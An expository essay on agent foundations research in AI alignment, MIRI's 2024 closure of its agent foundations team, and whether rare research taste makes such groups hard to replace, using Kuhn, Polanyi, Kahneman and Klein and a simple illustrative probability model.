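# Research taste and replaceability in preparadigmatic AI alignment theory

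## Agent foundations, MIRI and a field without agreed methods

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. Agent foundations is a small, theoretical part of alignment research. Its researchers study what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are, mostly through conceptual argument and mathematics, and they hope the answers will help align very capable AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, started this line of work and closed its agent foundations team in 2024.

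Some people in the field think that theory at such an early stage depends on a few researchers' judgement about which questions matter. They call this judgement research taste, and think much is lost when a group that has it stops working. Others reply that taste can be taught, that nobody can verify who has it, or that it matters less than its admirers suppose.

Most alignment research looks quite different from agent foundations. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey, divides the field into training AI systems to be aligned and gathering evidence about whether they are, and notes that the field's problems and methods closely follow developments in machine learning. The questions of agent foundations are more abstract, and many would remain if engineers replaced today's neural networks with something else.

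### An agent inside the world it reasons about

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant introduce the central difficulty with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She has no controller or screen, she is much smaller than her world, and her thinking is part of it.

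A good theory exists for agents like Alexei. In AIXI, a mathematical model by Marcus Hutter, the agent considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives each program *q* that fits its observations a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length, so simpler environments count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in all of these environments. But AIXI considers only environments that a computer could generate, and no computer could run AIXI, so it can never consider a world that contains itself.

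Emmy's first problem is that she is too small to hold a fully detailed model of her world. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* explains that such a model would have to include a fully detailed model of Emmy, which alone would be as big as she is. Standard Bayesian reasoning starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy cannot fit even one complete world on her list, so the list cannot include the true one.

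Her other trouble is choice. Suppose an agent may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. To compare the two, it has to work out what would happen if it took each. If it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, then taking the five has probability zero. The usual way of valuing an action uses the probability of an outcome given that action:

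P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action)

For the five-dollar bill this comes to 0/0, which is undefined.

An agent that reasons by logical proof can do even worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. With enough time to search, the program always takes the five, even though this rule looks safe. The cause is one sentence, P: "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

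- Suppose a proof of P exists. The program will find it and take the five.
- The first half of P is then true. So is the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the program does not take the ten.
- A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the program can prove this much about itself.
- Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, states that a system able to prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P.

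So the proof exists, and the program finds it and does not take the ten dollars. More computation does not help, because every step leading to the conclusion is valid.

This toy example is meant to show that the instruction "take the action with the best consequences" has no settled meaning for an agent that can predict itself. Demski and Garrabrant place this puzzle under decision theory and the problem of size under embedded world-models. The other two topics in their survey are closer to what people usually mean by alignment. Robust delegation is the problem of building a successor more intelligent than oneself that will still serve one's goals, which is roughly the problem facing people who build advanced AI. Subsystem alignment is the problem of searching for solutions without creating another agent with its own aims inside the search. Demski and Garrabrant regard all four as aspects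 of a single confusion about what an agent inside its world is.

### Fields before their first paradigm

Researchers explaining why such work is hard to judge often borrow the term "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used it for a past achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that a whole community accepts as the foundation for further research. He called research built on such an achievement "normal science". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm in this sense suggests new puzzles and ways of attacking them, and supplies the standard for judging proposed solutions. A scientist who works under one is like somebody doing a crossword, who can expect that an answer exists and that a skilled solver will find it.

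Kuhn thought that most sciences went through a period without a shared paradigm. Before Newton, one school thought light was particles that came off objects, another thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and a third explained it partly by something the eye gave out. Writers on optics had no common body of belief to take for granted, so each rebuilt the subject from the beginning and chose whichever observations suited the purpose. In their books, they argued with rival schools as much as they described nature.

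People in this position also could not tell which facts were important. Early collectors of electrical observations knew that a rubbed glass rod attracts chaff, but almost none recorded that the chaff then bounces off, because the bounce looked mechanical. Later investigators recognised it as electrical repulsion. Students of electricity could take their foundations as given and move on to narrower problems only after Benjamin Franklin's theory won general acceptance, which Kuhn dates to somewhere between 1740 and 1780. Kuhn also observes that a field's first paradigm has usually arrived together with specialised journals, learned societies and a place in the curriculum, which matter for the field's ability to replace its people.

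A field is "preparadigmatic" when its researchers do not yet share problems, methods and standards for judging results. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* applies the word to AI safety as a whole. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explanation from the agent foundations research group Dovetail, is more careful. It says that people in the field broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems, and that the gap is in the concepts, theories and methods for dealing with them. The survey *AI Alignment* similarly describes alignment in general as a set of research directions with a common goal but no common methodology. Standards of evidence are also still being developed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes some, including preregistration and a requirement that claims be in proportion to their evidence. It builds on essays in which the researcher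 Nora Ammann asks what counts as evidence in alignment and how to measure progress.

Others dispute the label "preparadigmatic". Some doubt that Kuhn's scheme has enough historical support to guide anyone, and some think that parts of alignment that study existing AI models, such as interpretability, have largely moved past that stage.

### Mathematical methods for a real-world object

Agent foundations fits Kuhn's account awkwardly in one respect. It consists largely of mathematics, which Kuhn exempted because he thought its first firm paradigms dated from prehistory. Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) explains most clearly how a field can have mature tools and still lack a paradigm.

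Altair, who works in the field, starts from textbook pictures of science and mathematics. In these, scientists look for theories that explain what they observe, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, and the theorems need not describe anything real. Altair wants to understand agents, which are real, but he works almost entirely with mathematics. He thinks this can work because agency, like computation, does not depend on the material that carries it out. But he and his colleagues are not sure which abstract thing agency is, so they have not settled which mathematical objects to study.

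His earlier *My research agenda in agent foundations* shows what this means from day to day. One of his questions is what optimisation is. Intuitively, a system optimises when something steers its state into a small part of all the states it could be in. Altair keeps a list of cases for testing any proposed definition: biological evolution, human beings, a gas at equilibrium, a ball rolling down a hill, and a cap that keeps water in a bottle. The ball also ends up in a small part of the places it could have been, and a good definition should make clear whether it is optimising, for reasons that also apply to an AI system. Altair describes nearly all of his work as "deconfusion", first of himself and then of others. He declines to give time estimates and expects even incremental results to take years.

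Altair also runs no experiments, and he says people keep asking him why. He answers in *Agent foundations* that the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, that building one to study would be far too dangerous, and that present AI models do not display the phenomenon he wants to study. He lacks understanding of facts he already has. He compares himself to Alan Turing, who in 1936 worked out what machines can and cannot compute without, as far as Altair can tell, doing any experiments.

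In a long reply to the post, a self-described outsider to AI safety disputes nearly every step of this argument. The critic argues that a few famous successes say little about the odds, because people remember the mathematics that turns out to be useful and forget the far larger amount of elegant mathematics that never does. Computation may also be a rare case of an intuitive idea that happened to formalise neatly. Humans and current AI models are both somewhat agent-like, and the critic sees no reason to trust a theory of agency about a superhuman machine if it explains nothing about either of them. Another commenter responds with a list of concepts that began as pure thought, from Einstein's ideas about simultaneity to information theory, and points out that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic replies that those ideas succeeded only because scientists afterwards tested them hard.

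That last reply is right about relativity but less convincing about Turing, whose definition of computation persuaded logicians before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Turing's work is also an uncertain model for Altair, though, because Turing wrote the 1936 paper to settle a question in mathematical logic, and a single favourable case cannot show that agency will formalise as well as computation did. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to about human beings and existing AI. Altair's list of test cases includes humans and existing AI, so he does check his definitions against the world, but only by thinking about examples.

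The exchange also helps show that the field lacks a shared standard for deciding whether the definitions in an agent foundations proof capture agency, or whether the theorem was worth proving. Anyone with the training can check the proof itself, but those two questions depend on somebody's judgement.

### MIRI's part

For about a decade, much of that judgement was concentrated in one organisation, MIRI, which was founded in 2000 and made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. From 2017 it put most of its effort into new, largely unpublished research directions, including a search for foundations for AI that would not rest on current machine-learning methods. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their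 main efforts there. He could not tell whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. His verdict did not cover agent foundations as such, which continued alongside the project. In the same update, MIRI named two frameworks as its most interesting public work of the year. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between agent and world as something to derive rather than assume, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism describes reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true world. Both bear directly on Emmy's troubles. But MIRI's leaders were by then pessimistic about most alignment proposals they had seen, including their own. According to MIRI (2025), technical research stopped being its main focus in about 2022, and it turned to warning the public and governments. *MIRI updates* announced that the agent foundations team left at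 the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers.

One of Kuhn's historical examples bears on how much a field loses from such a departure. He doubted that anyone exploring nature casually would ever have found the Leyden jar, the first device for storing electric charge. Yet at least two people developed it independently in the mid-1740s, before Franklin's theory gave the field its first paradigm. They could do so because several investigators already believed that electricity was a fluid, which one might try to bottle. Does anyone outside the former MIRI team hold beliefs that would lead them to the team's questions, and would they have reason to spend years on those questions?

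## The argument that the work would not be replaced

People who answer no to those questions tend to conclude that alignment research loses a great deal when such a group stops. If others would have reached the same results a year later, the results are delayed by a year, but if nobody else would have reached them, the field loses everything the group would have found.

### Replacing a person and replacing a result

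This is usually called replaceability, a term that comes from discussions of career choice. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, compares what a person achieves in a job with what the next most likely candidate would have achieved. The standard example is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned the job down, somebody else would probably have taken it, so her choice saved fewer than 100 lives. The careers charity 80,000 Hours made this argument one of its key ideas but later gave it less weight. According to its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), a skilled job often stays empty because no suitable substitute exists.

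For research, a more useful definition of replaceability is the degree to which others would produce the same results in time if a given person or group stopped. This is different from whether someone else would fill the job. An institute might hire a new theorist within months who never finds what the previous one would have found, or it might leave the post vacant while someone elsewhere publishes the theorem anyway. Timing matters because a result about aligning very capable AI is much less useful if it arrives after people have built the AI.

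### Five premises

The argument that a group like MIRI's agent foundations team is hard to replace runs as follows.

1. Progress in early theory depends on research taste more than on added labour.
2. Few people have the taste.
3. Those who have it cannot easily pass it on.
4. Academic venues and employers do not draw other capable people into the work.
5. The results matter, and people need them by some date.

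Therefore, if the main group stops, the field loses much of what it would have achieved.

No single author seems to have made this whole argument, so it is reconstructed here from several people's writing. Without the first premise, a funder could replace the group with a larger number of ordinary researchers. The claims about rarity and teaching rule out finding or training a few good researchers nearby. But physics is a large profession, so if one physicist in a thousand has the taste, there are plenty of possible substitutes, and the argument needs the fourth premise to explain why they stay in physics. The argument also assumes that the group in question contains the people with the taste.

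Eliezer Yudkowsky comes closest to stating the whole argument. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay from 2022, he writes that a billion dollars put into AI safety would produce mostly noise, because the field cannot recognise real progress. He also presents himself as the only person able to write such an essay unprompted, and says he does not know how to train this ability in others. He thinks most researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed. However, he does not argue that closing a particular team would be a great loss. His subject is the failure of the whole field, which in his view was losing anyway. A shorter edition, which MIRI last updated in May 2025, keeps the remark about a billion dollars but drops the passages about how rare the ability is.

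John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, accepts about half of this argument. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he reports that he has tried to train newcomers and now thinks nothing can substitute for years of technical study. He also thinks that funding and encouragement go mostly to people who pick easy problems. But he puts the required ability at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, and says that physicists who understand the hard problems tend to see ways to approach them immediately. If he is right, some replacements exist and the field has been recruiting in the wrong place, mainly through student clubs, so losing a group would be serious but repairable.

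The fullest case that nobody else would take up the work comes from MIRI (2015), in Nate Soares's answer to a reader who asked what MIRI would do that Google would not. Soares divided computer science problems into Class 1, which people can solve in principle but not in practice, and Class 2, which nobody knows how to solve even in principle. Playing perfect chess is a Class 1 problem, since a computer with unlimited time could search every possible game. The agent choosing between five and ten dollars faces a Class 2 problem, because more computation does not help it. Soares argued that companies work on Class 1 problems because they are profitable, and that most AI academics do so because their field had suffered from promising too much. He said MIRI's researchers could work on a Class 2 problem for years without having to teach, chase grants or look for publishable topics. He concluded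 that, at least in the near term, solutions to MIRI's problems were "most likely to come from MIRI and our collaborators".

This is nearly the conclusion of the reconstructed argument, although Soares was raising money at the time and spoke only of the specific problems MIRI had chosen. MIRI had picked those problems partly because nobody else seemed likely to work on them. MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact*, also from 2015, explains that the organisation avoided safety research on present-day AI systems because others would probably do it anyway. Choosing questions this way almost guarantees that a group will be hard to replace, whether or not the questions are any good.

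Soares also describes how AI scientists in industry reacted when he told them about the work. Some called the questions important, some thought the tools he wanted sounded impossible to get, and some asked why anybody needed them. All of them asked to hear about any answers. Soares attributes the neglect mostly to research incentives and habits. But the scientists who asked why anybody needed the tools may have judged them useless, in which case better incentives would not have brought those scientists in.

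MIRI's staff treated replaceability as an open question. In a public question session (MIRI, 2016), a reader asked what would make them give up on the organisation. Soares said he would think it less important if he became convinced that academia and industry would fill the gaps by default. His colleague Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gave a similar answer. Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's newer research programme on machine learning, conceded that others might study some of her topics anyway, "perhaps significantly later". Her answer suggests that replaceability depends partly on how much later others would do the work.

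Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, has since made the points about teaching and incentives more forcefully in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. He warns newcomers that they cannot get the understanding they need by reading. He adds that the value of the most important problems tends to be the hardest for outsiders to see, so people who work on them get less funding, mentorship and collaboration. He offers this as quick advice without evidence, and he does not know whether his own mentoring has succeeded.

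The premise about results and dates combines two claims, and several people accept only one of them. In the discussion below his advice, Benson-Tilsen compares aligning AI to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In this comparison, most agent foundations research is like the work of mathematicians following their curiosity, which eventually leads towards the calculus a rocket builder needs but takes a very long time. MIRI (2024) thinks it very unlikely that alignment research as a whole will progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Others doubt that the results matter for alignment at all. One of them is an early contributor whom a paper in the field credits with its main result. In a comment on Richard Ngo's *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, he describes agent foundations as an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy that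 has little connection to the AI systems people are now building.

The outside opinions available in 2016 were mixed on whether MIRI's team had research taste. Rob Bensinger of MIRI listed several in the question session. Reviewers for the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, were unimpressed by preliminary results that led to "logical induction", a way of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered the finished work important, so an observer could have formed opposite views of the team by looking at the same line of research a little earlier or later. Bensinger also acknowledged that no leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed MIRI's work on decision theory in any significant way.

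### What it means for a group to stop

"The group stops" can refer to three different events, and they do not cost the same.

If the organisation closes, its researchers certainly lose their salaries, their shared office, and the freedom Soares described to stay on one problem without winning a grant for it. A closure can also affect people who never worked there. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, whom MIRI had once supported, thinks that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of the same kind was doomed.

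**Its people disperse but go on working.** They keep their judgement but no longer work together every day, and they may lose their income. This would probably slow them down, though it might not. The same commenter criticises MIRI as something of an echo chamber that engages too little with earlier research and is poorly organised. If that is right, people who leave might do better elsewhere. The 2024 departure of MIRI's team fits this case, at least at first, though MIRI itself stayed open.

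**Its people leave the subject.** They might join an AI company, change fields or retire. This is the only case in which the field loses their taste altogether and the argument's conclusion applies in full. It can happen without a closure, if an organisation keeps its staff but moves them to other work.

### A simple model of the loss

A small model helps to show which of these differences matter most. It is purely illustrative, and nobody has measured the rates in it.

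Suppose that several researchers are looking for the same result independently, and that each finds it at a constant yearly rate. A rate of 0.01 means a chance of about 1% in any one year. Let *R* be the sum of everybody's rates. The chance that nobody finds the result in a short period Δ*t* is about 1 − *R*Δ*t*. Multiplying these chances together over *T* years gives e^(−*RT*), so the chance that somebody finds it within *T* years is

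1 − e^(−*RT*)

A group of 20 researchers with *R* = 0.2 would take five years on average to get the result. If people need it in ten years, the chance of having it by then is 0.865. If all 20 have equal rates, losing five lowers *R* to 0.15 and the chance to 0.777. If the five instead account for 0.18 of the total, losing them lowers *R* to 0.02 and the chance to 0.181. If those five disperse but continue at half their old rate, the chance is 0.667.

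| Situation | *R* | Within 2 years | Within 10 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 at work | 0.20 | 0.330 | 0.865 | over 0.999 |
| Equal rates, five leave the subject | 0.15 | 0.259 | 0.777 | over 0.999 |
| Concentrated rates, the five leave the subject | 0.02 | 0.039 | 0.181 | 0.865 |
| Concentrated rates, the five go on at half rate | 0.11 | 0.197 | 0.667 | over 0.999 |

Five of the 20 people leave in both the equal and the concentrated case, and the field was equally likely to succeed before they left. Over ten years, the chance of success falls by 0.088 in the equal case and by 0.684 in the concentrated case. Concentration accounts for the whole difference. An outsider who knew only the number of researchers and their total output could not tell which case the field was in.

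The model also makes the claim that taste counts for more than labour more precise. In the concentrated case, the 15 who remain share a rate of 0.02, or about 0.0013 each, so making up for the loss of the five would take another 135 people with that individual rate. If everyone's rate were equal, it would take five. The claims about rarity and teaching therefore concern how unequal the rates are and whether anyone can raise the low ones. The claim about venues and employers is that the 135 additional people will not join the field.

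With only two years to go, losing the five lowers the chance of finding the result from 0.330 to 0.039. This fall of 0.291 is less than half the fall over ten years, even though nobody can substitute for the five in either case. The fall is smaller because the group would probably have failed to find the result in two years anyway. It is slightly larger in proportion, but the absolute fall is the right measure of the group's worth, because multiplying it by the value of the result gives the expected loss.

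A very distant deadline shrinks the loss too, because the others have time to catch up. Over 100 years, the 15 remaining researchers have a chance of 0.865 by themselves, exactly what all 20 had over ten years. Their average wait is 50 years where it used to be five. If *R*′ is the total rate after the group leaves, the loss is greatest at

*T* = ln(*R*/*R*′) / (*R* − *R*′)

which comes to about 13 years with these numbers. The figure itself means little, since the rates are invented, but the loss will be small at both extremes and largest somewhere between them whatever the rates are.

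In 2015, MIRI's Soares did not expect AI systems smarter than people within a decade, though he did expect them this century. On that view, a talented group had time to succeed, but there was perhaps too little time for anyone else to repeat its work. By 2024, MIRI thought the field as a whole would very probably be too late. Someone who holds the later view can believe that taste is rare and unteachable and that nobody will replace the group, yet still think that closing it would make little difference.

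### What the model leaves out

In the model there is a single result to find, whereas theories usually grow by steps. Suppose a useful theory needs two findings, and nobody can start on the second before somebody has made the first. If each has the same rates as before, the chance of having both within *T* years is

1 − e^(−*RT*)(1 + *RT*)

In the concentrated case, the probability of completing the chain of results within ten years is 0.594 if everyone stays and 0.018 if the five leave. Within two years, it is only 0.062 even if they stay. Long chains of results therefore strengthen the case for keeping a rare group together when there is plenty of time, and weaken it when there is not. The model also keeps everyone's rate of findings fixed, although a group that writes up its first finding well makes the next one easier for people outside it.

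The model also leaves out the possibility that an extra researcher does harm. Yudkowsky worried that a billion dollars would produce noise that drowned out what little progress others were making. In the model's terms, new people would lower the rates of those already there. A respected group with poor taste could do the same by leading others into dead ends for years. Its departure would then help the field, and would help more the more closely others had followed it.

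Finally, a result can be worthless. If it has only a one in ten chance of helping to align anything, the expected loss over ten years in the concentrated case falls from 0.684 to about 0.068 of the value of a useful result. There may also be no result to find. One commenter on *What just happened* suspects that intelligence is too complicated for the kind of theory physicists have. Another replies that hardly anyone besides MIRI and a few academics has tried to build one. The small output so far is weak evidence on this question, because even if the result exists, researchers with a combined rate of 0.02 a year would have about a four in five chance of not finding it in a decade.

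## What research taste is and when it can be trusted

In that model, five researchers had high rates by assumption. People who apply the argument to real groups attribute such differences to research taste. The argument therefore depends on what taste is and whether anyone can tell good taste from bad.

*Research Taste*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, defines research taste as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". On this definition nobody can have bad taste, because an intuition that led nowhere would not count. W. I. B. Beveridge, a Cambridge professor of animal pathology, allowed for bad taste as well. In his book *The Art of Scientific Investigation*, excerpted in The Marginalian's *On Scientific Taste* (2012), he describes somebody who feels that a line of work is worth following, perhaps without knowing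 why. He says that only the results can show whether the feeling is reliable.

Beveridge's usage is more helpful here. Research taste is the judgement, often hard to put into words, that a researcher uses to choose questions, recognise progress and drop dead ends. It can be good or bad, and the argument about replaceability holds only if it is good.

### Four decisions

A theorist has to choose a question, and agent foundations offers far more of them than its few researchers could ever work on.

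Then she has to choose a formalisation, a mathematical object to stand in for a vague idea. If she adopts Altair's intuitive idea that an optimiser steers a system into few of its possible states, both the rolling ball and the bottle cap seem to count. If she also requires an optimiser to recover when something disturbs it, the ball still counts because it reaches the bottom even after a nudge, but the cap doesn't because a loose cap does not tighten itself. She could prove correct theorems about either definition, but they will be useless if she picks the wrong one.

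She also has to notice when a result matters. The early students of electricity failed at this when they ignored the bouncing chaff.

Finally, she has to know when to abandon a line of work. One sign, according to Beveridge, is that a hypothesis needs too many modifications. Nate Soares gave up hope in MIRI's unpublished research directions after about three years, and it is hard for an outsider to tell whether that was too early or too late.

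A researcher can be good at one of these decisions and bad at another. For example, they might choose excellent questions but keep working on them ten years too long.

### Intelligence, skill, knowledge and preference

An intelligent researcher may solve any problem that others set her and still be poor at choosing her own. Intelligence and taste are harder to separate in chess. Grandmasters quickly see the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never consider the best ones, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). But a player who could calculate fast enough would find the same moves without any feel for the position. Intelligence can therefore replace taste where somebody can work through all the options. Nobody can do that in research, because the possible questions are endless and a single one may take years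 to answer.

A mathematician's technical skill affects which theorems she should try to prove, as well as whether she can prove them. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that a scientist should pick a problem neither too hard nor too easy for him. On this view, an observer can't judge the choice from the problem alone, because a problem that suits one scientist may be a foolish choice for another.

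Domain knowledge includes knowing, for example, that somebody tried an idea in 1985 and why it failed. This knowledge can be hard to distinguish from taste when the person who has it cannot state it. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but who could not at first explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and extracted a list of signs that other nurses could learn. Some of the signs were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Some research taste may also turn out to be knowledge that nobody has written down.

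Researchers find it hardest to distinguish their own taste from mere preference. A mathematician who loves elegant structures will feel drawn to certain problems whether or not they lead anywhere. Her preference amounts to good taste only if the lines of research she likes succeed more often than those she doesn't, and she can't find this out by examining the feeling. Career incentives may also shape her preference. The biologist Uri Alon notes in *How to choose a good scientific problem* (2009) that scientists rarely discuss openly how they choose problems, and that this can lead people to choose whatever will get them published and employed. After a few years of this, a researcher might sincerely believe that she is interested in problems she chose for her career.

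### Knowing without being able to say why

People who claim to have research taste often cannot defend particular judgements. This makes the claim look suspicious, but Polanyi gave the best-known reason not to dismiss it in *Tacit Knowing* (1962): "There are things that we know but cannot tell." This is now usually called tacit knowledge. For example, most people can recognise a friend's face at a glance, but any description they could give would fit millions of other faces.

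His other favourite example was cycling. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he gives the rule that keeps a bicycle upright. A rider who is tilting by an angle *a* at speed *v* must steer towards the side she is falling to, along a curve whose radius *r* follows

*r* ∝ *v*²/*a*

Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it does not help anyone ride. Polanyi's explanation is that people rely on some things in order to attend to others. The cyclist relies on many small movements while attending to the road. A pianist who starts attending to his fingers may be unable to play.

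In a stricter demonstration of this point from 1949, the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of the syllables with an electric shock. The participants soon showed signs of expecting a shock at the right syllables, but could not identify those syllables when asked. Another psychologist disputed the finding for several years and then confirmed it.

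Polanyi thought scientific discovery worked in a similar way. He held that no rules explain how a scientist finds a good idea to start from, and that intuition is an everyday skill at guessing, with some chance of being right. The chance need not be high for the skill to be valuable. The audio journal Mars Hill Audio quotes him as saying that a method of guessing 10% better than average at roulette "would be worth millions". Similarly, a researcher whose taste raised her chance of finding a result from 1% to 2% a year would be worth two ordinary researchers, even though she would still fail almost every year.

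Scientists also use tacit judgement to decide what to ignore. In 1947, Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing surprisingly large amounts of energy to a metal wire. Polanyi thought this finding, if true, would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could not find a fault in the experiments, but none of them thought it worthwhile to repeat them or believed the results. As far as Polanyi could tell, they missed nothing by ignoring Rayleigh's work.

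So it is unfair to reject someone's taste just because she cannot give reasons for it. But in each of these examples, something other than the person's own feeling shows that the knowledge is real. The cyclist stays upright, and the experimenters had a list of the syllables that came before a shock. The physicists who ignored Rayleigh had a large body of settled physics to support their judgment. Polanyi's argument shows that tacit knowledge exists, but not whether a particular theorist has any.

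### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Kahneman and Klein tried to work out when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition is often excellent. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accept the view of the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon that intuition is a form of recognition, in which something about a situation calls up a pattern from memory. On this view, skilled intuition needs two conditions.

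- The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to what happens next.
- The person must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and unambiguous.

A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, so an experienced fire commander can learn to sense the danger. Share prices are different, because traders would already have acted on any public information that predicted them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts making long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. Good poker players, for example, lose many hands they played correctly.

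People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease to those patients and his hunches appeared to be correct.

They also warn that confidence is no substitute for these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. The training school's statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he continued to feel certain about them.

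### An experimenter, a mathematician and a theorist

Kahneman and Klein do not discuss AI research, but their conditions apply to it fairly directly.

A researcher who trains and tests AI models works in a fairly regular environment, where similar failures recur and a method that works on one model often works on the next. Many of her experiments finish within hours or days, so in a year she may see hundreds of her guesses succeed or fail. Her sense of which experiment to run next therefore deserves some trust, but her sense of which project to start deserves less, because projects take months and she completes only a few a year. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, thinks that researchers mostly learn taste from feedback. He offers the advice in *How I Think About My Research Process* to any experimental science "with short feedback loops, and possibly even beyond that".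 If she works on alignment, her experiments give only indirect evidence about whether a method that works on today's models will work on much more capable ones.

Pure mathematics also meets these conditions well. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found expertise among mathematicians, physicists and livestock judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. The rules of logic do not change, and a mathematician who suspects that a statement is true can try small cases and may find a counterexample within hours. She may wait decades to learn whether a theorem was worth proving, but she can study centuries of earlier mathematics to see which ideas people went on to use. Her colleagues' opinions also carry unusual weight, because being useful and interesting to mathematicians is much of what makes a theorem in pure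 mathematics good.

An agent foundations theorist does work similar to a mathematician's, but her goal lies outside mathematics, and people disagree about whether her environment is regular. If Alex Altair is right that agency does not depend on the material that implements it, there may be general facts about agents and signs that help her find them. If intelligence is too complicated for a general theory, her intuition has nothing to recognise. The answer may not be obvious in advance, just as it wasn't to Tetlock when he began his study.

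A theorist clearly has poor opportunities to practise. Nobody has yet used a theory of agency to align an AI system far more capable than people, so no theorist has seen a finished example of what she is trying to achieve. Altair expects incremental results to take years. The feedback that does arrive is ambiguous. Soares could not tell why MIRI's project had failed, and a researcher would draw a different lesson from each possible explanation.

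### The feedback dilemma

In experimental work, feedback can make up for mediocre taste, because a researcher can try ten ideas and keep the one that works. A theorist whose ideas each take years cannot do this, so choosing well at the start matters much more. This is a good reason to think that taste matters most in fields like agent foundations. But the shortage of feedback also makes it harder for theorists to acquire good taste and for anyone else to check who has it.

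Some invented numbers show how serious the checking problem is. Suppose ordinary researchers succeed in 10% of their projects. One researcher in ten has good taste and succeeds in 20%. If *p* is the chance of success in each project, the chance of at least two successes in five projects is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ − 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴

The probability of two or more successes is 0.081 for an ordinary researcher and 0.263 for one with good taste. But ordinary researchers are nine times as common, so only about 26% of the people with two or more successes have good taste. The others were lucky, and Kahneman and Klein warn that lucky people are prone to think they are skilled.

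Seeing more of a researcher's projects would make it easier to judge their taste. Suppose an observer wants to recognise about four in five researchers who have good taste, while mistakenly crediting no more than one in 20 ordinary researchers with it. The observer would need to see roughly 70 projects from each person. A researcher who tests one small idea a week would finish that many in about 16 months, but a theorist who completes a project every two years would need 140 years. These figures assume that everybody can recognise a successful project.

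None of this shows that theorists lack good taste, but a field's need for taste is not evidence that anyone in it has taste. The field might be in the earlier model's equal case, where losing five researchers matters much less. Kahneman and Klein would be more sceptical still, since they think an intuition formed without any opportunity to learn can only be correct by luck. However, their conditions apply to intuition, and theorists also give explicit arguments and proofs.

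### Where a theorist can get feedback

Proofs and counterexamples provide some of the missing feedback. A theorist who expects the proof-searching program to take the ten-dollar bill can discover in an afternoon that it takes the five. After enough such surprises, she will probably get better at sensing which definitions will fail. This gives her almost as much useful practice at choosing a formalisation as a mathematician gets.

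It is much less help in choosing a question, because the proof about the two bills is equally valid whether or not it has anything to do with real AI systems. It could even mislead her. Kahneman and Klein describe how people facing a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, when people are told that Julie, a graduating student, read fluently at age four, they tend to guess that her grades are as impressive as her early reading. A theorist whose only clear successes are neat theorems may likewise come to mistake a sense that a question will produce a neat theorem for a sense that it is important.

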